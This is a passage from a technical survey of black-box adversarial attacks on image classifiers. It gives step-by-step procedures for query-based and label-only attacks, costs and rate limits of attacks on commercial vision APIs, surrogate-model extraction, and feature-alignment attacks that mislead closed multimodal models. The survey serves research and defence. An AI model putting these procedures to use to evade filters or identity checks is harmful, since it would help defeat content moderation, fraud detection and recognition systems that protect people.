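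SimBA typically needed fewer queries with broad, smooth wave patterns than with single pixels. On a sample image, adding or subtracting a wave pattern lowered the score for the correct label in 98% of cases, compared with 73% for single pixels. In untargeted attacks on ResNet-50, another widely used ImageNet classifier, the wave version needed a median of 582 queries, compared with 944 for single pixels, but it failed on slightly more images. In targeted attacks, the medians were 4,854 queries for waves and 7,038 for single pixels. The single-pixel version succeeded on every image, while the wave version failed on about 2.5% of them even after 60,000 queries.

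SimBA limits the overall size of the change instead of using the perturbation budget ε. It measures that size by squaring the change to each pixel value, adding up the squares and taking the square root. A few pixels may therefore change a great deal, and the results can't be compared directly with those for an ε of 0.05.

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) changes colour values by the full amount allowed, ε, from the start. It first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each shifting the colour values up or down by ε. It then places a square at a random position, shifts each colour within it up or down by ε, and queries the model. It keeps the square only if doing so narrows the gap between the score for the correct label and the highest score for any other label. The first squares each cover 5% of the image, or about 50 by 50 pixels in a 224 by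 224 image, and later squares are smaller.

With an ε of 0.05, the untargeted attack fooled ResNet-50 on every image the model had classified correctly, taking a median of 11 queries and an average of 73. Inception v3 was harder to fool, with a median of 24 queries, an average of 197 and a failure rate of 0.3%. For VGG-16, the median was one query, so the opening stripes alone were enough for at least half the images.

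Much of this efficiency comes from the shape of the changes. These classifiers process an image through small square windows, and a solid square completely fills more of them than the same number of scattered pixels would. When Andriushchenko and colleagues scattered the changes but kept everything else the same, the average number of queries needed to fool ResNet-50 rose from 73 to 339.

### Following the boundary with labels alone

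An attacker who sees only labels cannot tell whether a change to an image is helping until the label flips. The Boundary Attack, introduced in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017), therefore starts with an image that the model already misclassifies, such as random noise, and moves it step by step towards the original photograph while keeping it misclassified.

At each step, the attack moves the image sideways in a random direction, without changing its distance from the original, and then moves it slightly closer to the original. It keeps the result only if the model still misclassifies the image. The attack also adjusts the length of its steps. If far fewer than half the sideways moves leave the image misclassified, the steps are too long for the local shape of the decision boundary, so the attack shortens them.

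The Boundary Attack follows a simple rule but is slow because it needs many queries. On ResNet-50, it made an average of about 1.2 million queries per image, across 20 images, before it stopped improving. DeepFool, a method with full access to the model, needed about 7 ordinary runs of the model and 37 gradient calculations per image. An attacker can stop the Boundary Attack much earlier if a faint change is good enough. In one targeted example, about 10,000 queries produced a picture that looked clearly like a tabby cat to people but that the model labelled as a Dalmatian.

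Working without gradients can also be an advantage, because some defences make the gradient nearly useless without moving the boundary much. One of them, defensive distillation, had cut the success of gradient-based attacks from almost 100% to 0.5%. The Boundary Attack relies only on where the label changes, so hiding the gradient does not affect it. Brendel and colleagues ran it on two models with this defence and still found adversarial examples. For handwritten digits, these were only slightly further from the originals than the examples found for undefended models, and for small photographs they were about one and a half times as far.

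The Boundary Attack learns almost nothing from the moves it rejects. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, used those failures as information. Their method repeats three operations:

1. Draw a line between the original and the current wrong image, and find the boundary by binary search: test the midpoint, keep the half of the line in which the label changes, and repeat. Ten tests narrow the position to about a thousandth of the line.
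2. At the boundary, add many small noise patterns u and note whether the model is wrong (+1) or right (−1) for each. The average of these signs times their patterns gives the approximate direction of the gradient.
3. Take a long step in that direction, and halve it until the model is wrong at the new position.

Operation 2 resembles NES but uses a yes-or-no answer instead of a difference in scores. It works only close to the boundary, because everywhere else the model gives every noisy copy the same label. The method uses 100 noise patterns in the first round and more in later ones, as the remaining improvements become harder to find.

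On ResNet-50, HopSkipJump found untargeted adversarial examples for half the images that changed no pixel by more than 0.057 after 1,000 queries and 0.017 after 5,000. The Boundary Attack reached only 0.262 and 0.234 with the same numbers of queries. That comparison is somewhat unfair, since Brendel and colleagues designed their attack to reduce the overall size of the change, not the largest change to any pixel. But HopSkipJump also did much better on overall size, at 2.30 against 31.95 after 5,000 queries.

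Targeted attacks still required many queries. Even after 20,000, HopSkipJump's median perturbation was 0.091, almost twice the usual limit. Chen and colleagues suggest this is partly because the search starts from an arbitrary photograph of the target class and may get stuck far from the best solution.

### Flipping signs, 2024 to 2026

The most efficient recent label-only attacks search among patterns that assign each pixel value a plus or minus sign. The attack moves every value by the same distance r in the direction of its sign. Each pattern has a smallest r at which the label changes, and the attack looks for a pattern where this distance is at most ε.

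An early version, RayS, starts with a plus sign everywhere, which brightens the whole image. It flips the signs in one half of the image, measures the distance to the boundary by binary search, and keeps the flip if the distance has shrunk. It then does the same for the other half, then for quarters, eighths and so on. *ADBA* (2024) saves many of these queries by comparing two patterns without measuring either exactly. It tests both at the same distance r. If only one fools the model, that one is better, and the comparison has taken only two queries. If both do, it reduces r until one stops working.

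Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, improved the starting pattern. Photographs vary more in broad shapes than in fine detail, and they found that many classifiers are also more sensitive to broad changes. Their method, DPAttack, generates random noise with the same mix of broad and fine variation as the photograph and keeps only its signs, which takes no queries. On ResNet-50, the average starting pattern reached the boundary at a distance of 0.078, compared with 0.354 for ADBA's, so the search began close to a budget of 0.05. DPAttack also flips neighbouring values with the same sign together, whereas RayS and ADBA cut the image into equal parts that may split a useful patch.

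An imperfect pattern can still fool the classifier. Liu and colleagues cite earlier findings that an attack can succeed on more than 70% of images if it gets the right sign for the 20% to 30% of pixel values that matter most.

DPAttack's advantage over ADBA shrinks as the query limit rises. In untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 with an ε of 0.05, DPAttack succeeded on 55% of 200 images within 50 queries, compared with 22.5% for ADBA. Within 1,000 queries, the rates were 97.5% and 93.5%. With a limit of 3,000, DPAttack succeeded on every image, using a median of 39 queries and an average of 180.

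Liu and colleagues also report that HopSkipJump succeeded on only 21% of images within 5,000 queries. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Chen and colleagues, who got at least half their images within 0.017 using the same number of queries on the same type of classifier. The two teams may have used different settings or starting images. HopSkipJump's reported success rate also falls from 23% to 21% when the query limit rises from 3,000 to 5,000, which could not happen within a single run, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. The comparison with ADBA is more informative because ADBA performed strongly in the same tests.

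### Comparing the query counts

Query counts depend on the attacker's goal, the classifier, the permitted change to the image and the stopping rule, as well as on the attacker's access to the model. The table separates these factors as far as the published results allow.

| Attack | What the attacker sees | Goal and classifier | Permitted change | Queries per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | All scores | Targeted, Inception v3 | ε = 0.05 | Median 11,550 |
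| NES, partial scores | Top label and its score | Targeted, Inception v3 | ε = 0.05 | Median 49,624 |
| NES, label-only | Top label | Targeted, Inception v3 | ε = 0.05 | Median 2.7 million |
| SimBA, single pixels | Scores | Untargeted, ResNet-50 | Overall size | Median 944, average 1,665 |
| SimBA, single pixels | Scores | Targeted, ResNet-50 | Overall size | Median 7,038, average 7,899 |
| Square Attack | All scores | Untargeted, ResNet-50 | ε = 0.05 | Median 11, average 73 |
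| Boundary Attack | Top label | Untargeted, ResNet-50 | As small as possible | Average 1.2 million |
| HopSkipJump | Top label | Untargeted, ResNet-50 | As small as possible | 1,000 for a median change of 0.057 |
| DPAttack | Top label | Untargeted, ResNet-50 | ε = 0.05 | Median 39, average 180 |

The stopping rule alone can change the reported number of queries by a factor of ten. Guo and colleagues list an average of 123,407 queries for the Boundary Attack on ResNet-50, taken from another team's rerun, while Brendel and colleagues let the attack continue to about 1.2 million. Reruns can also make an older method look worse than it is. When Guo and colleagues ran NES with its default settings, the untargeted attack needed more queries and failed more often than the targeted one, although the untargeted goal is easier. The defaults probably did not suit the untargeted task.

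*RLGPA* (2026) warns against comparing query counts from score-based and label-only attacks directly, because a full set of scores contains much more information than one label. The counts can still show how much an attacker loses when a service withholds its scores. In 2018, the targeted label-only attack needed more than 200 times as many queries as the one with full scores. For untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 with the same ε, the counts for Square Attack and DPAttack now differ by a factor of only two to four. The two teams used different samples of images, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but an attacker who will accept any wrong label no longer needs thousands of queries to make up for missing scores.

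This report has no comparable figure for targeted attacks, where the search must find an image that the classifier assigns one particular label out of a thousand. Researchers are still working on these attacks, and *GuidedRay* (2026) tries to improve them by exploring a more diverse set of directions.

An attack that uses fewer queries can still be riskier for the attacker, because some answers have worse consequences than others. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) addresses this problem. For example, if an image filter detects forbidden content, the operator may review the account, whereas an image that passes attracts no attention. An ordinary binary search tests the midpoint whichever answer is likely. The paper's alternative searches more cautiously and chooses its noise so that more of the queries get the harmless answer, which lowers the overall risk even if it takes more queries.

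## Do such loops work on commercial image services, and do real attackers use them?

Perturbation loops work on commercial services. Between 2017 and 2019, four research teams used them to fool image services from Google, Clarifai and Baidu. Researchers have since fooled newer versions of such services, most recently with only 10 to 20 queries per image. There is much less evidence that criminals use these loops. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that attackers outside the laboratory prefer tricks that take less effort, and the best-documented frauds against face recognition fit that view.

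### The first tests on live services

In 2017 Brendel and colleagues ran their Boundary Attack on two Clarifai models, one that recognised more than 500 brands and one that recognised more than 10,000 celebrities. Clarifai returned confidence scores, but the team used only the top name, as if they had label-only access. They cropped photographs around a clearly visible logo or face, resized them to 100 by 100 pixels, and counted an attack as successful when Clarifai returned a different name or none.

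They published five altered pictures for each model, without query counts or a success rate. The Clarifai models were generally harder to fool than the ImageNet classifiers in the same study. For most pictures, the value of a typical pixel had to change roughly 100 to 300 times as much, though a few, including one with the Shell logo, needed changes no larger than those that had fooled the ImageNet classifiers. Some had slightly visible noise, but most still looked almost identical to the originals.

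Ilyas and colleagues tried a targeted attack on Google Cloud Vision, a general labelling service with several thousand possible labels. They wanted the service to label a photograph of skiers "dog" instead of "skiing" and "ski". They used their loop for partial scores, starting from a photograph of a dog. The final picture would look like skiers to people, but Google's top label was "dog", with a score of 91%. Google also returned "snow" (84%) and "winter" (67%), so the classifier still recognised the setting.

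The team allowed an ε of 0.1, twice the limit in their laboratory tests. They showed one successful image and gave no query count for it. Their median of 49,624 queries for attacks with partial scores was measured on a laboratory model, so the Google attack may have needed far more or far fewer.

Du and colleagues did give query counts for their attack, which starts from a plain grey square. Clarifai's food model labelled the square "vegetable". The team chose "apple", the thirteenth label on the list, and after about 5,000 queries the model returned it with 90% confidence. Baidu's animal model took three stages:

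1. 1,500 queries pushed "non-animal" out of the top five labels.
2. Another 2,400 brought "purple heron" to the top, with a score of only 0.042.
3. A further 3,000 raised that score to 0.243, ten times the score of the next label.

In both cases the team picked a target that the service had already listed, which is easier than reaching an arbitrary label.

In the largest of these early tests, Guo and colleagues ran SimBA on Google Cloud Vision with 50 random images. They counted an attack as successful when all three of the original top labels had disappeared from the top of the list. The loop tracked the highest score among those three labels and kept any change that lowered it. It succeeded on about 70% of the images within 5,000 queries, compared with 25% for a rival method that was designed for label-only access and so did not use the scores.

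In one example, Google's classifier had already mislabelled an unaltered picture of camera equipment as "gun" (61%) and "weapon" (53%). The loop raised both scores to 94%, a smaller change than the final scores alone suggest.

| Attack | Service | Goal | Images | Queries per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | Clarifai, brands and celebrities | Any other name, or none | Five shown for each model | Not published |
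| NES, partial scores | Google Cloud Vision | "Dog" for a picture of skiers | One shown | Not published |
| Region Attack (Du and colleagues) | Clarifai, food | "Apple" for a grey square | One shown | About 5,000 |
| Region Attack | Baidu, animals | "Purple heron" for a grey square | One shown | 6,900 |
| SimBA | Google Cloud Vision | Remove the top three labels | 50 | Up to 5,000, with 70% success |

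Only the SimBA test has a success rate. The others prove that an attack was possible on the pictures shown, but the researchers may have tried many pictures before choosing which to print.

### What makes a live service harder to attack

Google published no list of labels, so an attacker could send thousands of queries aiming for a label that the service never returns. Both teams that attempted targeted attacks avoided this. Ilyas and colleagues started from a photograph that Google already labelled "dog", and Du and colleagues chose from the labels they could already see.

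A loop can work with scores that are not probabilities, because it uses only whether a score rose or fell. Short lists of scores are a bigger problem because the label the loop is tracking may drop off, and the length of the lists on Google's service varied from picture to picture. Du and colleagues tried their attack on Inception v3 with only the top 20 scores. They needed 10,820 queries to turn the grey square into an image labelled "whistle", compared with an average of 1,701 when they had all the scores. The higher figure comes from a single attempt, so the typical increase could be quite different.

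Services may also filter, rescale or clean up pictures before the model receives them, usually without telling the customer how, and Apruzzese and colleagues point out that some inputs never reach the model. Suppose a service shrinks each picture by averaging every block of 4 by 4 pixels into one. If an attacker moves each of the 16 values up or down by ε at random, most of the changes cancel and the average typically moves by only ε/4, whereas moving all 16 in the same direction moves the average by the full ε. Broad patterns are therefore safer than fine noise when the attacker doesn't know how the service processes pictures.

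Hidden processing, such as resizing, hinders a query loop less than an attack prepared offline. Each answer already reflects the resizing, so the loop drops changes that do not survive it. Attackers can also exploit resizing itself. Apruzzese and colleagues describe an attack in which preprocessing changed the picture's content, and the model then correctly labelled the altered picture.

Rate limits slow the attacker down. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) lists the limits of several face services. Microsoft's Azure Face allowed 20 requests a minute on its free tier and 10 a second by default on paid tiers. Face++ allowed about 3 a second on its commercial plans, and Amazon Rekognition allowed 25 to 100 a second for operations such as detecting faces. As a rough guide, the table applies three of these limits to query counts from the attacks on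 object classifiers.

| Queries needed | At 20 a minute | At 3 a second | At 10 a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 minute | 7 seconds | 2 seconds |
| 5,000 | 4.2 hours | 28 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 49,624 | 41 hours | 4.6 hours | 83 minutes |
| 2.7 million | 94 days | 10 days | 3 days |

Clarifai charged $2.40 per thousand queries in 2018. Du and colleagues reported a price of $1.20 per thousand, which puts the cost of their "apple" example at about $6. Google charged $1.50 per thousand when Guo and colleagues ran SimBA, so each picture cost at most $7.50. Some older attacks would have cost up to $150 per picture, so the team compared SimBA with only one other attack on the live service.

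Prices per query do not seem to have changed much since, but attacks now need far fewer queries. *From Head to Tail* (2025) puts commercial face recognition at $0.001 or more per call. At $0.001, an attack that needs 20 queries would cost about two cents.

### Tests from 2022 to 2026

Clarifai's celebrity model was also the target in *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries* (2022). The researchers got Clarifai's permission to use the public API for the study, within an agreed budget. Their targeted attack had to make the model mistake one celebrity for another specific one out of more than 10,000. They altered the portraits with a GAN, a type of neural network that generates pictures, and did not require the changes to be small. They ran the attack on five random pairs of celebrities, using about 20,000 queries per portrait. Like Brendel and colleagues five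 years earlier, they found the commercial model harder to fool than their own.

*GreedyPixel* (2025) lowered the score of the correct label on Google Cloud Vision and Amazon Rekognition, in some cases to zero. Its loop changes the picture one pixel at a time, in an order set by a surrogate model. For each pixel, it tries all eight ways of moving the three colour values up or down by ε and keeps the best one if it helps. The paper shows only examples from these two services and gives no success rate for them.

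In laboratory tests, GreedyPixel needed thousands of queries and still often failed when it could make only small changes to an image. With an ε of about 0.016, a third of the usual 0.05, it fooled ResNet-50 on 60% of ImageNet pictures within 20,000 queries, and used 13,152 on average. An attacker could still afford that many queries on Google's or Amazon's service, but the provider could easily notice them in its logs.

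*DP-TRAE* (2025) reports a 92% success rate on 50 images against Baidu's object recognition service, where the goal was to change the top three labels. The attack began with a perturbation from a surrogate model and refined it with a limited number of queries, and it succeeded on many of the images before reaching the limit. The researchers designed the method to protect privacy by letting people alter their own photographs so that recognition software misreads them, and later restore the originals.

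Another 2025 test, *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling*, used only surrogates and is useful here mainly for its baseline, the accuracy of four Chinese labelling services on unaltered pictures. Alibaba's service got 81.3% right, Huawei's 64.3%, Baidu's 48.5% and Tencent's 47.0%. With error rates this high, an attack reported to fool Tencent's service on half the pictures may have had no effect, unless the researchers first excluded the pictures that the service already got wrong.

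Liu and colleagues reported the lowest query counts. Their label-only DPAttack needed 10 to 20 queries on Google Cloud Vision, Tencent, Baidu and Imagga, while an earlier label-only method needed tens or hundreds. These counts are below the median of 39 they reported for ResNet-50 in the laboratory, although the early tests on Clarifai had found commercial models harder to fool.

The services may have become easier to fool, but the scoring may also explain part of the difference. DPAttack is untargeted, and a general labelling service has many overlapping labels. If "snow" replaces "skiing" as the top label, the label has changed but the service has hardly made a mistake. Guo and colleagues set a harder test by requiring the attack to displace all three top labels, and a query count under their rule would be more informative. Even so, rate limits and prices no longer provide much protection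 against an attacker who will accept any change of label.

### "Real attackers don't compute gradients"

Apruzzese and colleagues accept that these attacks work, but argue that attackers choose the cheapest method that does the job and that researchers have concentrated on methods few attackers would choose. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 63% used images and only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion. Only 20% included experiments on real machine-learning systems. Apruzzese's team came from two universities and from companies including Meta and Norton, and included Hyrum Anderson, who had taken part in Microsoft's Azure exercise.

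To see what attackers actually do, they studied a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. The detector combines several image classifiers that check for features such as logos, login forms and visual similarity to the real site. It blocks or allows most pages automatically and sends those with inconclusive scores to human analysts.

In July 2022 the detector processed hundreds of thousands of pages involving the 40 most commonly imitated websites, and 9,174 had inconclusive scores. Two of the researchers looked through the screenshots for possible adversarial examples and stopped when they had 100 candidates, after about 4,600 pages. Most of the rest had inconclusive scores for reasons unrelated to attacks, such as a new logo or a background that kept changing.

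The 100 candidates relied on simple tricks, and some pages used more than one:

| Trick | Pages |
|---|---|
| Changed the style of the company name | 25 |
| Blurred the logo | 23 |
| Cropped the picture | 20 |
| Left out the company name | 16 |
| Left out the logo | 13 |
| Used a different logo | 12 |
| Stretched the logo | 11 |
| Duplicated forms or images | 10 |
| Added background patterns | 8 |
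| Disguised the login wording, for example as "Passwrd" | 6 |
| Masked part of the picture | 3 |

Cropping, stretching, blurring and masking make it harder for software to read the text in a picture, and phishers have used these tricks for decades. Nothing in the phishing pages suggested an optimised pattern of small pixel changes, but the researchers say they cannot be certain because only the attackers know how they made the pages.

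MITRE lists the study in ATLAS as an incident. According to its entry, the altered logos got past the model that looks for brand imitations, but other parts of the system flagged the pages. Apruzzese and colleagues write that the system had left the same pages for analysts to decide. In both accounts the tricks worked on part of the system, but neither shows how many pages got through all of it.

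The phishing study is good evidence about this kind of target, but a perturbation loop would have been hard to run there anyway. To learn whether the detector had flagged a phishing page, an attacker would have had to buy the security product, visit the page with it, and wait for the page to appear on a blocklist. Facebook's spam defences, which the same paper describes, are just as hard to probe. They check first for automated activity, then for fake accounts and suspicious behaviour, and classify the content of a post only at the end. A blocked spammer does not learn which check triggered the block, and the same post may get a different response the next time. A labelling API, by contrast, answers every query immediately, usually with scores.

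In a 2021 competition, contestants could query seven phishing detectors and see their output. They had to alter ten phishing pages, without changing how the pages looked, until every detector gave each page a low phishing score. Queries were unlimited, but the number a team used affected its ranking. Four teams beat every detector on every page, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries.

The winners, two scientists from Kaspersky, had planned to copy the detectors and attack the copies. After seeing how few queries the leaders were using, they relied on their knowledge of web pages instead. They submitted their final solution on day 42, the last day. The team with 9,982 queries probably automated its search and needed little human effort. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that query counts alone are a poor measure of what an attack costs. The result also weakens their main argument, because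 an attacker who pays little for queries and isn't competing for a ranking may find automated search cheaper than weeks of expert work.

### Frauds that needed no perturbation

Two incidents in ATLAS involve far larger sums than any known perturbation attack. The tax fraud in Shanghai began in 2018 and brought in $77 million. Two people set up a shell company and got past the tax office's face recognition with a hijacked camera feed, so the system received pictures they had chosen instead of a live view. They then used their access to the tax system to send invoices to supposed clients.

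Between October 2020 and December 2021, a man wearing wigs used stolen identities to make false claims and took at least $3.4 million from California's unemployment office. MITRE attributes this to flaws in ID.me's identity checks at the time, which accepted his forged licences.

The face comparison at ID.me was probably correct every time, since the same man was in the selfie and on the licence. Making that model resistant to adversarial examples would not have stopped him, but a better check of the licences might have. The Shanghai system likewise needed a way to check where its pictures came from, which is a separate task from recognising the face in them.

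Newer cases follow the same approach with better fakes. In 2024 the red team of iProov, which sells face verification, fed face-swapped pictures into a mobile identity check and got past both the face recognition and the test for a live person. That October, the security company Cato Networks reported on ProKYC, a tool sold to criminals that produces forged identity documents and matching selfie videos. Fraudsters can use it to open accounts at cryptocurrency exchanges. ProKYC's buyers do not need to understand the technology, so technical difficulty protects a system only until somebody packages the attack as a product. Somebody could sell perturbation loops the same way if they became profitable.

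### How far the evidence goes

People often draw a broader argument from the title *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* than it states. SimBA and Square Attack, which rely on random changes, do not calculate gradients either. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) makes this point about malware. An attacker could use fuzzing, a standard security technique that feeds a program many varied inputs, and select the variants that best evade the detector. The paper assumes that such an attacker exists and does not document one. Still, a phisher who crops a logo, checks whether the page stays up, then tries a different crop is running a slow perturbation loop by hand.

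The objection remains common in 2026. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies it to systems that monitor network traffic for intrusions. Outsiders cannot see inside these models or send them queries, and attackers cannot freely change the properties of network traffic because they depend on one another. The paper repeats an earlier finding that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients, but it does not conduct a new search. MITRE's evidence ratings in ATLAS are consistent with this finding, as they are higher for changes made by hand than for optimisation through queries.

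Some sceptics also doubt that anyone has a motive. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world cases, most of them from ATLAS. In some, the attack would have achieved nothing a real attacker wanted. In others, academics attacked a production system without malice, and it is unclear who else would do so. This criticism applies well to the picture of skiers labelled "dog", because nobody gains from it. It is weaker for attacks on filters that block forbidden pictures, for attacks on brand detectors that phishers already try to evade, and for attempts by people to hide their own photographs from recognition software.

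The lack of recorded attacks may also partly reflect how people look for them. In the phishing study, Apruzzese and colleagues searched only the pages with inconclusive scores. They would therefore have missed the most successful evasions, in which the detector confidently classified a phishing page as harmless, whether the attacker had repeatedly adjusted the page or used another method.

Public incident collections have a similar gap. In August 2022 the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of failures and harms, held more than 1,600 reports, but a search for "evasion" found only two and one for "adversarial machine learning" found six. Reporters rarely use those terms, and they write about cases with visible victims. The ID.me fraud became public because money went missing and the man went to prison. Someone who gets a single banned picture past a filter leaves no such evidence.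 Entries also differ greatly in size. ATLAS counts 180 false claims as one incident and the phishing pages as another. Incident counts therefore cannot show how common any method is, and the gaps are not evidence that perturbation attacks are common.

Coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs on request, have probably also weakened the cost argument since 2022. The loop itself was already simple to build, since SimBA takes fewer than 20 lines of code and Ilyas and colleagues published theirs. In a discussion quoted by Apruzzese and colleagues, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, said that for a criminal business the optimisation is cheap, and the expensive part is engineering a tool that produces varied attacks without an obvious common signature. Coding agents can do much of that engineering, though the saving is inferred from what they can do, not measured.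 Repeating the 2021 phishing competition with agents in place of some of the teams would help measure it.

The companies that run image services have the best evidence of whether real attackers use such loops. A long loop sends them thousands of nearly identical pictures, and *From Head to Tail* notes that a provider can easily detect and block large numbers of similar requests. Providers could search their old logs for these runs and publish how many they find. Attacks with 10 to 20 queries would be harder to count, because a customer who uploads several edits of the same photograph leaves a similar record.

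## How much does a public model or a home-made copy help an attacker?

An attacker with a good surrogate may need only one query to the target. The attacker alters an image using the surrogate, where queries are free and no provider keeps a log, and then sends the result to the live service. Images made entirely on free public models now mislead some leading commercial AI models more than half the time. How much a surrogate helps depends on what it has in common with the target. Published success rates also depend heavily on what researchers count as a success.

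### Why models share weaknesses

Models trained on similar data learn to rely on similar cues, so a change that hides those cues from one model often hides them from another. The match does not have to be close. Take again a classifier that adds up 270,000 pixel values, each with a weight of +0.001 or −0.001. An attacker who knows the sign of every weight can lower the total by 270 × ε. An attacker with a surrogate knows only the surrogate's signs. Suppose these agree with the target's signs at a share p of the positions. Changes at those positions lower the target's total and changes everywhere else raise it, which leaves a net drop of

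270 × ε × (2p − 1)

If p is 0.5, the drop is zero and the surrogate is useless. If p is 0.6, the drop is 54 × ε, so an ε of about 0.019 lowers the total by 1. If the attacker knew every sign, an ε of 0.0037 would be enough. With the poor surrogate, the attacker has to change each pixel five times as much, but the change is still well within a budget of 0.05.

Real classifiers share weaknesses to different degrees, depending on their design. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, altered 1,000 photographs using ResNet-50 as the surrogate and an ε of 16/255 (about 0.063), then tested other classifiers on them. The table gives the percentage of altered photographs that each classifier got wrong.

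| Method used on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 itself | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large step along the gradient | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 |
| Ten small steps | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 |
| Gradient relevance attack | 97.5 | 84.6 | 81.9 | 46.3 |

Ten small steps fooled ResNet-50, the surrogate, almost every time but transferred worse to other models than one crude step. Small refinements exploit details peculiar to the surrogate, so they carry over less well, just as finely tuned images stopped working once somebody printed and photographed them. Momentum, which carries part of each step's direction into the next, reduces the influence of some of those details. The gradient relevance attack also uses gradients measured at nearby images, so it favours changes that work on those images too. ViT, a vision transformer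 that processes an image as a sequence of patches, was the hardest of the four models to fool. The other three are convolutional networks.

Optimizing an attack further on the surrogate can even reduce its success on other models. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *On Success and Simplicity*, studied an attack on models that match pictures with captions. The attack altered the caption, then the picture, then the caption again. The last stage pushed the picture and caption further apart on the surrogate, but removing it raised the success rate on a different model from 32.4% to 35.7%.

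### Where attackers get a surrogate

The best surrogate is the public model the target is based on, as in Microsoft's edge exercise. If the company has not changed that model, the attacker can expect results like those in the ResNet-50 column of the table, but further training makes transfer less certain.

An unrelated open model is free and requires no contact with the target, but the attacker has to hope that the two models are similar enough for an attack on one to work on the other. Building a copy from a published design can improve the odds. In an exercise that MITRE dates to 2020, researchers at Palo Alto Networks tested their own company's detector for the web traffic that malware exchanges with its operators. They took a design from a public paper, trained it on data similar to the company's and got similar performance. They altered their samples, queried "the model" and adjusted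 the samples until they evaded it. MITRE's summary doesn't specify whether these queries went to the copy or to the product.

Keeping a model private does not prevent others from building a copy. OpenAI at first withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because of concerns about misuse, but released a smaller version and a technical description. Researchers at Brown University used these and open-source material to replicate the full model in August 2019, before OpenAI released it.

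An attacker can also train a surrogate on the target's own answers. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2017) established this method in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. It needs label-only access and works in rounds:

1. Collect a small set of suitable inputs, such as pictures of handwritten digits.
2. Send them to the target and record its labels.
3. Train a surrogate on these pairs of inputs and labels.
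4. Use the surrogate's gradients to alter each input in the direction in which the surrogate's answer changes fastest. The new inputs tend to lie nearer the decision boundary, where the target's labels are most informative.
5. Send the new inputs to the target, add its labels to the training set and train again.

After a few rounds, the attacker makes adversarial examples on the surrogate. In a test on digit classifiers hosted by three companies, MetaMind's model misclassified 84% of the altered digits, Amazon's 96% and Google's 89%. Digits are an easy case, with ten classes and simple shapes, and the test counted any wrong answer as a success.

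An attacker has to restart a perturbation loop for every image but can reuse a trained copy for any number of them. The copy only has to make mistakes on the same inputs as the target, which is easier than recovering the target's parameters.

### Copies of an email filter, a translator and a malware detector

Researchers at Silent Break Security collected scores from Proofpoint's email headers and used them to train a copy of the filter. According to MITRE, Proofpoint's system scored each word in a message on several variables and treated the message as spam if the total was too low. Suppose that replacing "prize" with "meeting" in a message, with no other changes, raises its score from 40 to 55. In that message, "meeting" is worth 15 points more than "prize". A copy trained on many scored messages can estimate the value of words that nobody has tested in isolation.

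The researchers used what they learned from the copy to write malicious emails that scored well, and the live system did not detect them. MITRE gives no count of the emails that got through. The weakness is listed in the public register of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2019-20634. Recipients did not need the scores, so Proofpoint could have withheld them without making the filter less useful.

A translation service has no such option, because the translations that help an attacker are also its product. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, collected translations from the public websites and APIs of commercial services and used them to train a copy. Each translated sentence gave them a complete training example, with far more information than a label. The copy came close to the quality of the commercial services. The researchers used it to search for adversarial inputs,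 which they then entered on the real websites. On Google Translate and Systran, the inputs changed particular words in the translation, produced vulgar output or made whole sentences disappear. MITRE also lists Bing Translator as a target, but not among the services where these failures occurred.

In the Kaspersky case, the attackers' advantage came from knowing the classifier's inputs. The antivirus software measured files on the user's own computer, so the researchers could build their stand-in on the same measurements as the hidden classifier. A copy that worked from the raw files would have had to infer which properties mattered, and its mistakes might have had little in common with the real detector's. MITRE concludes that knowing these properties is enough for an attack. However, Kaspersky's own staff ran the test, and they may have understood the measurements more quickly than an outsider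 would.

All three teams were researchers, and MITRE records their cases as exercises. The cases show that the method works on commercial products, but not that criminals use it.

### Making a model describe another picture

Most of the recent transfer research targets multimodal models, which accept pictures as well as text. These models usually start with a vision encoder, a network that turns a picture into lists of numbers called features. Pictures with similar content get similar features, and the language part of the model uses these features to write its answer. Companies keep their encoders secret, but many open ones exist. The best known is CLIP, which was trained on captioned pictures.

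An attacker who wants a cat described as a teapot can therefore work on open encoders alone. The attacker takes a photograph of a teapot and alters the cat photograph until the two have similar features. Let x be the cat photograph, x′ its altered version, T the teapot photograph and f_m(x) the features that encoder m gives to x. The attacker looks for the x′ that minimises

sum over encoders m of [ 1 − cos( f_m(x′), f_m(T) ) ]

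while no pixel value moves by more than ε. The cosine is 1 if two sets of features point in the same direction and 0 if they have nothing in common. Several encoders are better than one for the same reason that expectation over transformation uses many views. A change that works on all of them is less likely to depend on the quirks of any single encoder, and so more likely to work on a hidden one.

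The most successful published version is the attack by Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. They used five open encoders, three of them versions of CLIP, and repeated four operations 300 times:

1. Make five copies of the current image, from a quarter to four times the original brightness, each with a random colour shift.
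2. Run every copy through all five encoders and compare the features with those of the target picture.
3. Calculate the gradient for each copy and average the results.
4. Move each pixel value by 1/255 in the helpful direction, and keep it within 16/255 of the original.

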